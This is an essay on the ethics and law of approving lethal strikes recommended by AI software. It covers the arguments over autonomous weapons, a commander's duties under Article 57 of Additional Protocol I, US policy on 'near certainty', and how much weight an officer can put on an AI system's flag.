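An army could easily tell a poorly trained person to verify a list of targets and press a button. Asaro says that such a person "may be no better than an automaton". He adds that we rightly hold people less responsible for decisions made in a rush or without the facts, and that designing a system to produce such decisions is itself irresponsible. If an officer has ten minutes to review forty files, much of the blame belongs to whoever set that workload.

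### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues allow, for the sake of argument, that a weapon might make decisions as good as a soldier's. They object to it anyway:

1. A person who kills in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes certain attitudes, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is always something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even when it picks the right target.

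Purves and his co-authors support the first step with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who enlists to kill people he hates but never breaks the rules of war. The other is a sociopath who also obeys the rules, but to whom moral reasons mean nothing. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to fight. Armies do recruit a few sociopaths by accident, but they say that deploying autonomous weapons would be like recruiting sociopaths in large numbers as a matter of policy. They think there is a strong reason against using such weapons, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

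Miller (2025) argues that software cannot respond to moral reasons as such, only to physical stand-ins for them. It might, for instance, shoot at armed figures in a certain colour of uniform when no other figures are near. However, The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to interpret and respond appropriately to people's expressions of blame. That would make it sensitive to moral criticism in some way, though a sociopath can also learn to change his behaviour when blamed.

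More fundamentally, philosophers disagree about whether the killer's reasons matter at all. Leveringhaus distinguishes a tradition derived from Thomas Aquinas, which focuses on the intentions of the person using force, from one that focuses on whether the target has made himself liable to attack. If only the target's liability matters, the launcher's crew cannot complain about their killer's state of mind. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers who proposed the argument, have since acknowledged this difficulty. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker write that critics have struggled to explain why it should make a significant moral difference to a combatant whether a human or a machine kills him.

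Others reply that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that ordinary troops are likely, but not certain, to do so, and that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* holds that a machine need only do better than the average soldier. It cites a US Army medical survey from the Iraq War and calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted or had seen "staggering". Many of the troops also said they did not know what counted as a war crime.

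The survey is good evidence about frightened and angry people on the ground, but weaker evidence about an officer approving strikes from a desk, who is more likely to go wrong through haste or misplaced trust in the software. The imaginary sociopath also has no bad reasons, since he hates nobody, but he still lacks good ones. The officer who approves strikes without reading them is in much the same position. He could respond to the moral reasons for and against killing the people in the truck, but he has not considered any. If the argument about right reasons counts against the machine, it also counts against his approval.

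### The freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus defends keeping a human in the decision on different grounds, arguing that killing an enemy soldier is often permissible but rarely desirable. A person with permission and orders to kill can still refuse out of pity, whereas an autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a target. Replacing the person therefore removes a chance that somebody will be spared.

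Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make this a legal argument in *Programmed to Obey*. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. They worry that autonomous weapons would always use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target. They borrow an example that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell did not shoot an enemy soldier he saw running half dressed along a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands.

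No rule in the law of armed conflict requires a human to stay in control, and there is only modest support for inferring such a duty. A lawyer could appeal to the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. But when the Red Cross tried to derive a different duty from general principles, to use the least harmful means against a legitimate target, important states and commentators rejected the attempt. Loose reasoning from principles also helps those who oppose such duties, because military lawyers can stretch "necessity" just as humanitarian lawyers stretch "humanity".

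Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, published General Comment 36, its interpretation of the right to life. The committee read the right as including a life with dignity. It also said that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation unless they have established that using them conforms with the right to life. In battle the law of armed conflict normally takes priority over human rights law because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that the law of armed conflict does not address this aspect of dignity, so the two bodies of law do not conflict here and human rights law can fill the gap, as some scholars say it does for privacy.

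The comment acknowledges the limits of this case. It raises "difficult legal and ethical questions" without answering them, and almost nobody has applied human rights law to decisions about whom to attack in battle. The right to life is not absolute, so a state could argue that a more accurate weapon justifies giving up human control. The comment's reading is a respectable proposal for what the law should become, but it would be hard to rely on in court today.

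The power to refuse can save people from attacks advised by software only if the approver learns enough about them to have a reason to use it. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that a human remains free as long as he has the formal power to say no, even if he nearly always defers to the software. On that view, an officer who approves a strike without reading the file has exercised human choice. That standard is too low. Orwell held his fire because he could see that the enemy soldier was holding up his trousers as he ran. An officer who sees only the word "launcher" sees no one to pity, and one who doesn't look at the file won't notice a child beside the truck.

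Leveringhaus accepts that existing weapons already weaken this freedom. NATO pilots over Kosovo bombed from 15,000 feet without seeing their targets, though each still had to decide whether to release the bomb. He also accepts that autonomous weapons might be justified if they saved enough lives. A designer could program a weapon to hold its fire in some cases where the law allows it to attack, which Shany and Shereshevsky admit would weaken their argument.

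### If the software makes fewer mistakes

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to develop these weapons and that the case for a ban has to outweigh them. The most obvious reason is that a more accurate weapon may wrong fewer people. Suppose that in every hundred strikes, officers choosing targets hit ten lorries by mistake, while the software would hit four. Insisting on the officers would then kill six more farmers. Nagel's test counts against the human here, because it is hard to imagine telling those six families that the army had a better method but did not use it because it wanted a person to choose.

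Asaro replies that if software is that good, the army should use it to advise people. Suppose the software recommends a hundred strikes, 96 on launchers and four on lorries, and the officer can refuse strikes but not add any. He cannot increase the number of lorries hit, and if he catches one of the four, three farmers die instead of four. But if he also wrongly refuses five of the strikes on launchers, those five launchers may go on to fire rockets at a town.

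| | Lorries hit | Launchers hit | Launchers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers choose the targets | 10 | 90 | not comparable |
| Software alone | 4 | 96 | 0 |
| Software, with an officer who can refuse | 3 | 91 | 5 |

So the argument from accuracy is very strong against letting officers choose targets without the software's help. It is much weaker against letting them veto the software's choices, because its strength there depends on what the spared launchers would have done. The calculation also assumes that the veto changes nothing else. Delay can lead to more deaths if a family walks into the yard while the officer reads. And if the staff start passing on weaker recommendations because they expect the officer to catch the bad ones, more farmers could die with an officer than without one.

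### A reason or a name

Defenders of machine targeting can also argue that the reasons belong to the institution, so no single person needs to have them. An army has rules of engagement, legal reviews and intelligence reports, and few commanders could reconstruct everything that went into selecting one target.

Miller describes a soldier who reports a man digging, apparently to bury a bomb. A drone crew studies the man from several angles and correctly concludes that he is laying one. The commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each does part of the job, and they share the aim of killing the man only if they know that he is laying a bomb. Miller holds each of them morally responsible for the killing, jointly with the others. The operator can rely on the crew's conclusion without repeating their work.

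But on Miller's account, joint responsibility belongs to the people in the institution. The arrangement works because the crew members looked at the images and judged what the man was doing. If software replaces them and everyone else assumes its label is right, each person can point to someone else's reason, but nobody has judged what the man was doing. Adding the commander's signature does not by itself fix this.

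An officer's signature can make the reasons in the file the officer's own, if the officer has read them and agrees. The same is true of a judge who signs an opinion that a clerk drafted. If she signs it without reading it, the parties learn which judge to complain about, but she has not judged their case.

In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, the ethicist Esther Reed starts from the claim that when someone is killed, people are entitled to demand that another person answer for it. Reed finds versions of this demand in many religions and cultures, including the passage in Genesis that requires a reckoning for bloodshed. If a weapon cannot answer for a killing, then some person must always be accountable for the use of lethal force.

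Holding a person accountable for a decision does not show that they had good reasons for it. Reed proposes "imputed accountability", which means holding someone accountable for an act even if they did not commit it. She thinks this is necessary because decisions about autonomous weapons are spread among designers, buyers, commanders and states, and the ordinary ways of holding each of them to account often fail. A signature could therefore satisfy Reed's demand without meeting any of Asaro's conditions.

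That arrangement is risky for the officer. If every inquiry stops at the person who signed the approval, the people who gave him forty files and ten minutes have little reason to change anything. Reed's idea can also apply to these people, who never touched the file but decided how quickly others had to approve it, and it is fairer when it does.

### Who hears the reasons

An officer who explains himself to his colonel has answered to someone, but not to the farmer's family. Secrecy affects each possible audience differently.

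| Audience | What it can do with the reasons | What secrecy usually leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Superiors | Correct, retrain or dismiss the officer | Almost everything, if they ask |
| Military lawyers | Object beforehand, or advise an inquiry | The file, though they work for the same army |
| Legislators | Question officials, change the law, withhold money | Closed briefings that they cannot repeat |
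| Courts | Try a soldier or review a decision | Closed hearings, or no case at all |
| The public | Protest, campaign and vote | Official assurances and what reporters discover |
| Victims and families | Dispute the reasons and seek redress | Often only the damage, and sometimes money |

The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks defends giving reasons even when most of these audiences will never hear them. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), she argues that officials are still somewhat constrained when they must explain classified decisions to other officials, congressional committees or a court sitting in private. An insider with clearance can also ask about details that a journalist would never see. If Deeks is right, secrecy is a weak justification for having no written reasons at all.

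AI makes this harder for insiders too. Deeks's later book, *The Double Black Box* (2025), is about software that people struggle to understand, used inside agencies that outsiders cannot observe. A committee with full clearance might read the officer's explanation that the software's confidence was high and still be unable to tell whether that confidence was justified.

Insiders also tend to share the army's view of what counts as success, and none of them represents the people a strike could harm. Courts might consider those people's interests, but they are often reluctant to hear such cases. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), a father sued to stop the US government from killing his son, who was reportedly on its target list. A federal judge dismissed the case, partly on the ground that the question was for the elected branches of government to decide.

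Whether secrecy wrongs victims depends on what the attacker owes them. Nagel asks for a justification that the attacker could offer to the victim. An officer can apply that test alone and in secret, by asking whether anything in the file would be fit to say to the driver. Reed's reckoning requires someone to actually give the family an answer, so a classified memorandum is not enough.

Governments sometimes pay families instead. Leveringhaus recalls that the United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians shot by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who had left his base without permission and acted outside the chain of command. Payment can acknowledge a wrong and help a family to live, but a farmer's widow does not learn from it why an officer thought her husband's lorry was a rocket launcher, or whether the officer had looked at it.

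## What must a commander have established before approving an attack?

The officer can tell the widow why he thought the lorry was a launcher only if he had a reason to think so before he approved the strike. The law of armed conflict specifies much of what that reason must cover, mainly in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties.

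The article places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". During negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that only high commands could realistically carry them out. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that most states now reject that reading. The British military manual applies the duties to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. An officer who can refuse a recommended strike has that discretion, so the duties apply to him however junior he is.

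### The duties in Article 57

The article opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements. Its more specific duties concern attacks. Before approving one, a commander must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
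- refrain from any attack that can be expected to harm civilians excessively in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated"

Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the commander must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Forces must warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

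The commander does not have to verify the target in person. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006), Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that commanders nearly always work from other people's reports. Intelligence staff are responsible for unreliable information, while the commander is responsible for a bad decision made on good information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. But suspicion alone is never enough to approve an attack. Quéguiner criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, which relied on intercepted satellite phone signals. These signals show where a phone is, but its owner may have given it to someone else.

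The commander also needs information about the target's surroundings to estimate civilian harm. The same information helps the commander choose a weapon and method. For the truck by the farm, the commander might pick a smaller warhead or wait until the farmer has gone to market. If the file lists only one weapon, the commander has to ask whether there was an alternative.

The duty to refrain from excessive harm, which lawyers call proportionality, permits some attacks that will probably kill civilians. The treaty doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify. Armies have nevertheless introduced thresholds such as the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that decision-support systems can help to protect civilians,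 but warns that they may reduce proportionality to this kind of arithmetic. Officers may then treat any strike below the cutoff as lawful. An attack on a launcher that is expected to kill one farmer is below almost any cutoff, but it is still excessive if the launcher is already wrecked. The commander therefore needs to know what the attack would achieve as well as how many people it would probably kill.

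### What counts as feasible

An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. Negotiators thought this unrealistic and settled on a duty to make an effort. Many states have since defined feasible precautions as those practicable given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. A commander may consider the danger to troops sent for a closer look, or whether a scarce drone is needed elsewhere. An army need not own the best sensors, but Quéguiner argues that it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it.

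The duty to verify a target concerns effort, so whether an officer has met it depends on the evidence behind his approval, not on what the missile hit. An officer who approves an attack without opening the file breaches the duty even if the missile destroys a real launcher, because he could feasibly have read the file. He may rely on his staff's checks, but only if he has grounds to believe they carried them out.

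It is harder to say what is feasible for an officer who has ten minutes to review forty files, or fifteen seconds for each. If forty launchers are about to fire on a town, the enemy has created the time pressure, and nobody can fairly expect a long review. But if the software simply produces recommendations faster than the staff can read them, the army is responsible for the pressure and could add reviewers or send fewer files. A duty to do what is feasible would require very little if an army could meet it by pointing to a backlog it had created.

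For targets that appear suddenly, Quéguiner allows faster procedures with criteria fixed beforehand, as long as the procedures leave room for practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's account of the 2003 war in Iraq. According to that account, estimates of civilian harm usually worked fairly well for planned targets, but when targets appeared suddenly there was too little time, and the bombing was often disproportionate.

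### How much doubt is too much

Even a thorough check can leave some doubt. Under the Protocol, a commander who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar presumption applies to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions, and Sari finds that authorities disagree widely about it.

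Under the ICRC's commentary, a commander who has even slight doubt about a target should seek more information. Critics call this unrealistic, because intelligence in war is seldom complete. Under the British manual, a possible civilian gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a belief held in good faith and rules out "mere speculation". An officer who approved a hundred strikes, each on a truck that was 51 percent likely to be a launcher, would meet the Norwegian standard but should expect about 49 of the trucks not to be launchers.

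Sari sides with scholars who think it a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. In their view, the certainty a commander needs depends on the military advantage of the attack and the harm that a misidentification would do. A simple calculation shows how such a scale could work, although no treaty prescribes it. Let *p* be the probability that the truck is a launcher, *A* the value of destroying a launcher, and *H* the harm of destroying a lorry and killing its driver. The strike does more good than harm on average if:

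*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* ÷ (*A* + *H*)

If the harm is nine times as great as the benefit, the commander must be more than 90 percent sure. If the launcher may be about to fire on a town, and the benefit is as great as the harm, just over 50 percent is enough. But if the benefit is three times as great as the harm, the formula permits an attack at anything above 25 percent, even when the truck is probably not a launcher. That is very hard to reconcile with a rule that resolves doubt in favour of civilians. A sliding scale therefore needs a minimum, and it is difficult to see how it could be lower than Norway's.

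### The reasonable commander

Courts judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available at the time. This reasonable commander standard is meant to keep them from substituting their own decisions. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a version of it to General Stanislav Galić, whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić's 2019 appeal, judges similarly asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that an object was contributing to military action.

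The information "available" to a commander includes what he could reasonably have obtained, so a court would consider a warning in a file he had not read. He also may not rely on a mere possibility. In the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence could not succeed merely by asserting that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the particular target and found none.

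The standard is looser for proportionality, because reasonable commanders can weigh a launcher against a life differently. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor accepted that officers with different backgrounds and combat experience would not always agree in close cases. A court will therefore condemn only a decision outside the range of those reasonable commanders might have made. Dorsey's worry about judgment applies to this range too, because if most commanders come to accept the software's estimate of civilian harm without question, an officer who does the same may look reasonable.

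### States that have not joined the Protocol

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I, but they must still obey customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as law. According to the ICRC, the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities are also customary law and apply both to wars between states and to civil wars. *Principle of precautions*, a legal note by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists the treaty's articles on precautions alongside the ICRC's numbered customary rules. Rules 15 to 20 cover constant care, verification, choice of means, proportionality, cancellation and warning.

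Sari also treats the duty to verify as customary law, and the Pentagon tells attackers in its law of war manual to review the accuracy and reliability of their information about a target. The ICRC also lists the duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets, but the United States denies that this duty is customary. An American commander who approves a strike on the truck therefore has almost the same legal duties as a Norwegian one, though the two governments differ about how much doubt he may accept.

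### Which checks a machine can make

The duty to verify sounds like a single act, but Sari divides it into four:

1. gathering information about the target
2. assessing how reliable that information is
3. deciding whether a target of that description is lawful to attack, which Sari calls legal characterisation
4. confirming that the object in the weapon's path is the one that the earlier checks concerned, which Sari calls individuation

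A commander must establish all of this about the particular object to be attacked. Sari points out that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that a commander cannot tell from this whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The checks must also be recent. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that a target still has to be checked after it has been put on an approved list. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit using it has moved elsewhere. If Kevin Baker is right that people had failed to update a database before the strike on the school in Minab, they neglected the duty to keep the checks recent.

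Software can already do much of the work. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area listening for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives on a radar whose signal matches. People decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be. The munition gathers some of the information, assesses the reliability of the signal and picks out the individual radar. Sari considers this a modest delegation because the signal the Harpy detects is what makes the radar a target.

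A weapon that recognises launchers by their appearance checks its target indirectly, by matching visual features it has learned to associate with launchers. The check is only as good as that association. Sari discusses Israel's SPICE-250 bomb, whose maker advertises this kind of recognition. If such a weapon also adjusted its own target profiles or its threshold for a match, it would start to make the legal decision rather than just apply one.

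The ICRC holds that machines may do technical tasks but people must determine whether an attack is lawful. For an autonomous weapon, it wants the user to determine this on activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out. Sari objects that the user has no particular target to assess when the weapon is launched. Anyone who insists that only a person may make the full legal assessment must therefore conclude that such weapons are always unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. The ICRC could answer that a user has in effect assessed everything the weapon could hit if they confine it to a small area for a short time, after confirming that nothing civilian there resembles the target. That answer works for an empty stretch of sea, but not for a valley full of farm lorries that the weapon could mistake for military trucks.

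Sari argues that a machine may perform any of the four checks if it meets the standard that the law sets for people. If people can feasibly verify a target better than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. They need not take part if waiting for them would destroy the military advantage and that loss would clearly outweigh any protection gained.

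Proportionality is harder to delegate, because nobody can weigh an attack's harm against its advantage until a person or machine has picked the target. Sari thinks the weapon must then send what it detects to a person, make the judgment itself, or break off the attack when it detects civilians. He reports near-universal agreement that AI cannot yet make this judgment well enough.

Even if Sari is right, someone has to decide which objects are lawful targets, how certain a match must be and whether the system is good enough for the place where it will be used. In the case of the truck by the farm, the commander approves the attack before the last check, so he should know who or what will match the file's description to a vehicle on the ground. Whether the software's label is good evidence is a separate question.

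### The Targeted Killings judgment

The fullest judicial list of reasons for a planned killing is in *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, which lawyers usually call the Targeted Killings judgment. Israel's Supreme Court issued it in December 2006, in a challenge to Israel's policy of killing people it accused of planning or carrying out attacks. By the petitioners' count, the policy had killed close to 300 members of armed groups by the end of 2005, along with about 150 people near them.

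Aharon Barak, the court's retired president, wrote the main opinion. He treated the fighting as an international armed conflict, and the members of armed groups as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The court held that the lawfulness of each killing depended on the circumstances, and it set conditions rather than banning or approving the policy as a whole.

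The army must have strong information about who the person is and what he has been doing. In a passage Sari quotes, the court required information "which has been most thoroughly verified" and called the army's burden heavy. If there is doubt, the army must check further before it attacks.

The army may not kill the person if a less harmful means is available. If soldiers can arrest him for trial, they should, although the court accepted that an arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous for them. This goes beyond Article 57, which requires attackers to limit harm to civilians but gives the target no right to be captured rather than killed. The court drew the condition from the principle of proportionality in Israel's domestic law, so the condition does not automatically bind other states.

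The expected harm to bystanders must also be proportionate. The court gave the example of a sniper firing from a balcony. Soldiers may shoot back even if they might hit a neighbour, but they may not bomb the building from the air and kill dozens of residents.

After the attack, an independent investigation must examine what happened and whether the army identified the right person. Where appropriate, the state should compensate innocent people it harmed. This requirement also affects the decision to approve the attack, because investigators can check the identification only if the army has kept the evidence for it.

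The judgment's list of conditions is valuable, but the court did not test any individual killing against them. The judgment also concerned civilians who take part in fighting, so if the launcher's crew are enemy soldiers, a commander may attack them without considering arrest. If the army decided that the farmer who lets them park under his trees was taking part and wanted to target him, the less-harmful-means condition would protect him.

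### "Near certainty" in American policy

The United States has set stricter standards for its strikes on suspected terrorists than the law requires. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), issued under President Barack Obama, applied outside the United States and areas of active hostilities. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the rules required "near certainty" both that the lawful target was present and that the attack would not injure or kill non-combatants. Officials also had to find that capture was not feasible and that no other reasonable alternative would deal with the threat.

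Trump replaced them with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). These kept the requirement of "near certainty" that non-combatants would not be harmed and a general preference for capture. The press reported that the rules required only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present, but this can't be checked against the published text because officials blacked out the relevant words. The rules also allow agencies to propose variations if they justify each one.

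In October 2022 President Joe Biden tightened the standards again in the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum*. Kokotakis (2023), writing after the government declassified part of the text, reported that operators needed the president's permission for strikes outside conventional war zones and near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules*, based on press reports before the declassification, adds that the memorandum restored the requirement of near certainty that the target was present.

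| Rules | Certainty that the target is present | Certainty that no civilians will be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017 | Blacked out; "reasonable certainty" in press reports | Near certainty |
| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty in press reports | Near certainty |
| Trump, since January 2025 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |

The 2017 rules are in force, according to the latest annual account, the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). It covers 2025 and states that Trump restored them on 30 January of that year, when he rescinded Biden's memorandum. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that Hegseth signed a directive the following month giving commanders more authority to approve strikes and widening the range of people they could target. The published rules therefore still require "near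 certainty" about civilians, but unpublished variations may have weakened that requirement for particular countries.

The standard about civilians is much stricter than proportionality, which permits expected civilian deaths so long as they are not excessive. But the rules do not quantify "near certainty", courts cannot enforce them, and the president may authorise action inconsistent with them. They also cover only counterterrorism, so a commander hunting launchers in a war against another state works under the law of armed conflict and that campaign's rules of engagement. "Reasonable certainty" is more relevant to that commander, because NATO doctrine uses the phrase for the final identification of a target before an attack.

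### The minimum reasons

Article 57 requires a commander to do certain things before an attack, but it does not require him to state his reasons or write them down. It is a further proposal that he should be able to state them. It is a modest one, though, since an officer who has carried out the duties will already know most of the answers. For the truck by the farm, he should be able to state at least the following:

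| Reason | What the officer might answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the target is, and why it is lawful to attack | An enemy rocket launcher, ready for use | Legal duty |
| What the evidence is, and how recent and reliable | Clear images from two sensors, ten minutes old | Legal duty |
| What doubt remains, and why it is acceptable | One camera's view is partly blocked, but the other shows launch rails | Legal duty; states set different thresholds |
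| Why this weapon, method and time | A small warhead, while the farmer is away | Legal duty, as far as feasible |
| What the attack would achieve, and why the expected civilian harm is not excessive | It would stop rockets hitting a town; the blast might damage a barn | Legal duty |
| Who will confirm the target just before impact | The pilot, over a live link | Legal duty to confirm, on Sari's reading; naming who will do it is a proposal |
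| Why he is nearly certain that no civilian will be hurt | Not required for this strike | US counterterrorism policy |
| Why capture or a less harmful means would not work | Not required against enemy soldiers | Israeli law for civilians taking part in hostilities; US counterterrorism policy |
| What he checked himself, and what he took from staff or software | He studied the images; staff estimated the damage | Proposed |
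| What the best evidence against the strike is | Grain lorries use the same road | Proposed |

The last item has a precedent in Obama's rules, which required agencies that wanted to capture a suspect to prepare a profile explaining disagreements among intelligence analysts and, where appropriate, noting gaps and contradictory reports. It would be odd to require less for a decision to kill. An officer who can name the best evidence against a strike has probably also looked at the file.

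## Can an AI recommendation count as a reason?

An AI system's flag helps to justify a strike only if the officer who approved the strike knows something about how reliable the flags are. If an inquiry asks him why he thought the truck was a launcher and he answers that the system flagged it, he has explained only how the file reached him. He can learn something from a new flag if he has watched the software pick out launchers in the same valley for a month and seen how often it was wrong. But if he knows only that the army bought the software, he can infer little more than that procurement officials thought it was good.

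Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything until a person vouches for it. Their argument draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom:

1. To assert something is to make a commitment that other people may ask you to defend.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible.
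4. So a machine cannot assert anything, and its output is not testimony.

Brandom's example is a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees a red thing. The parrot may never be wrong, but it works only as a measuring instrument. A listener may conclude that something red is nearby, because the squawks and red things go together, but the listener, not the parrot, is responsible for that conclusion.

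The parrot example also shows that their claim is too strong. The listener has learned something from the parrot, just as a nurse who has checked a thermometer has good reason to think a patient has a fever. A flag can therefore be evidence without being testimony. But somebody still has to know how closely flags correlate with launchers, and has to answer for relying on them. Sparrow and Flenady allow that this person need not understand how the software works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it perform reliably over time.

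*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat AI output much like testimony. They argue with a chatbot and accept its corrections, as they would not with an instrument such as a thermometer. But this habit does not settle who is responsible for a mistake. An army can stop trusting a villager who lied about a launcher, and may even prosecute him. If a strike based on a chatbot's false claim kills a farmer, someone else has to answer for the death, even if the chatbot later retracts the claim.

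In Sparrow and Flenady's terms, an officer who says only that "the machine said so" is trying to escape blame. To justify himself, he would have to say why he trusted the machine. They also warn that an institution may hold people responsible for output they had no means of checking. That would be unfair to an officer whose superiors never told him the software's error rate.

### Instruments, informants and experts

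People often rely on sources that they cannot fully check. What makes this reasonable depends on the source.

| Source | What makes it reasonable to rely on it | What the officer should ask about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument, such as a thermometer | Known reliability in the conditions of use | Has anyone tested it on trucks under trees, with these sensors? |
| Informant, such as a villager | A position to know, honesty, independence from other sources, and answers to questions | Does it draw on the same data as the rest of the file, and can anyone check its answers? |
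| Expert, such as a radiologist | A better record than one's own on this kind of question | Is it good at this kind of question, and does it lack anything I know? |

The label an AI puts on a truck is most like an instrument reading. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to giving any weapon a single reliability score. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps cleaning it. Some errors are entirely predictable. For example, a missile that homes in on the strongest radio signal will hit a civilian transmitter if that transmitter's signal is the strongest in the area.

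Testing before deployment can supply only part of this knowledge. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that it is almost impossible to assemble test data that covers everything on a battlefield. They also describe how the Pentagon's Maven software began as a tool for analysing video, and how operators experimented with it and began using it for targeting. A good record at finding vehicles in video would not show that the software was good at choosing which ones to attack.

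An officer would want to know different things about an informant's report than about a software recommendation. A villager who reports a launcher may have seen it himself or heard about it in the market, and he may have a feud with the farmer. The officer can test his account by asking how many wheels the launcher had. Personal feuds don't affect software, but an enemy can fool it with a decoy. It is harder to establish whether the software's recommendation adds anything to the other evidence, because the "second source" in the file may be based on the same drone footage.

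An expert deserves more deference, but philosophers disagree about how much. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes a view on which a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it is simple. If software mistakes lorries for launchers less often than the officer does, then mixing in his opinion will tend to make the result worse. Lange rejects this view and argues that the output should count as one weighty reason among others. The user should normally defer, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

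- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

For example, the officer may know that the software mislabelled three milk tankers last week, or that the farmers' cooperative is moving grain today. Lange's view fits targeting better than full deference does, because people on the ground often know things that no sensor has recorded. But it doesn't justify overruling a well-tested system on a hunch. Lange also thinks few current systems meet the conditions for such deference.

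### How often a flag is right

The share of military buildings that a detector finds can be very different from the share of its flags that are right. Imagine a town with 1,000 buildings, of which 20 are military. A detector flags 95 percent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

- Military buildings flagged: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Other buildings flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49
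- Share of flags that are right: 19 ÷ (19 + 49) = about 28 percent

The detector sorts 950 of the 1,000 buildings correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. But an officer who struck every flagged building would hit 49 homes, shops and schools along with 19 military buildings. The false flags outnumber the true ones because far more of the buildings are civilian than military.

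Odds make it easy to add further evidence. Before the detector runs, the odds that a given building is military are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The detector is 19 times as likely to flag a military building as a civilian one (95 percent against 5 percent), so its likelihood ratio is 19. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 19 to 49, which is again a probability of 28 percent.

Now suppose a radio team listens for military signals and detects them from 80 percent of military buildings and 8 percent of others. A detection has a likelihood ratio of 10, so if the team detects signals from a flagged building, the odds that the building is military rise to 190 to 49, a probability of about 80 percent. If it detects none, the probability falls to about 8 percent. The check is valuable partly because it can produce evidence against the strike.

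This calculation assumes that the radio team's mistakes are independent of the detector's. A second program that studies the same satellite images would probably make many of the same mistakes, because a warehouse with lorries in the yard could fool both. Suppose it confirms 18 of the 19 true flags and 44 of the 49 false ones. A building flagged by both programs is then military in 18 cases out of 62, or 29 percent of the time. The file would show two systems in agreement, but the officer would know hardly any more than before. A human analyst who sees the same image already labelled may not add much either, because people tend to accept a machine's answer.

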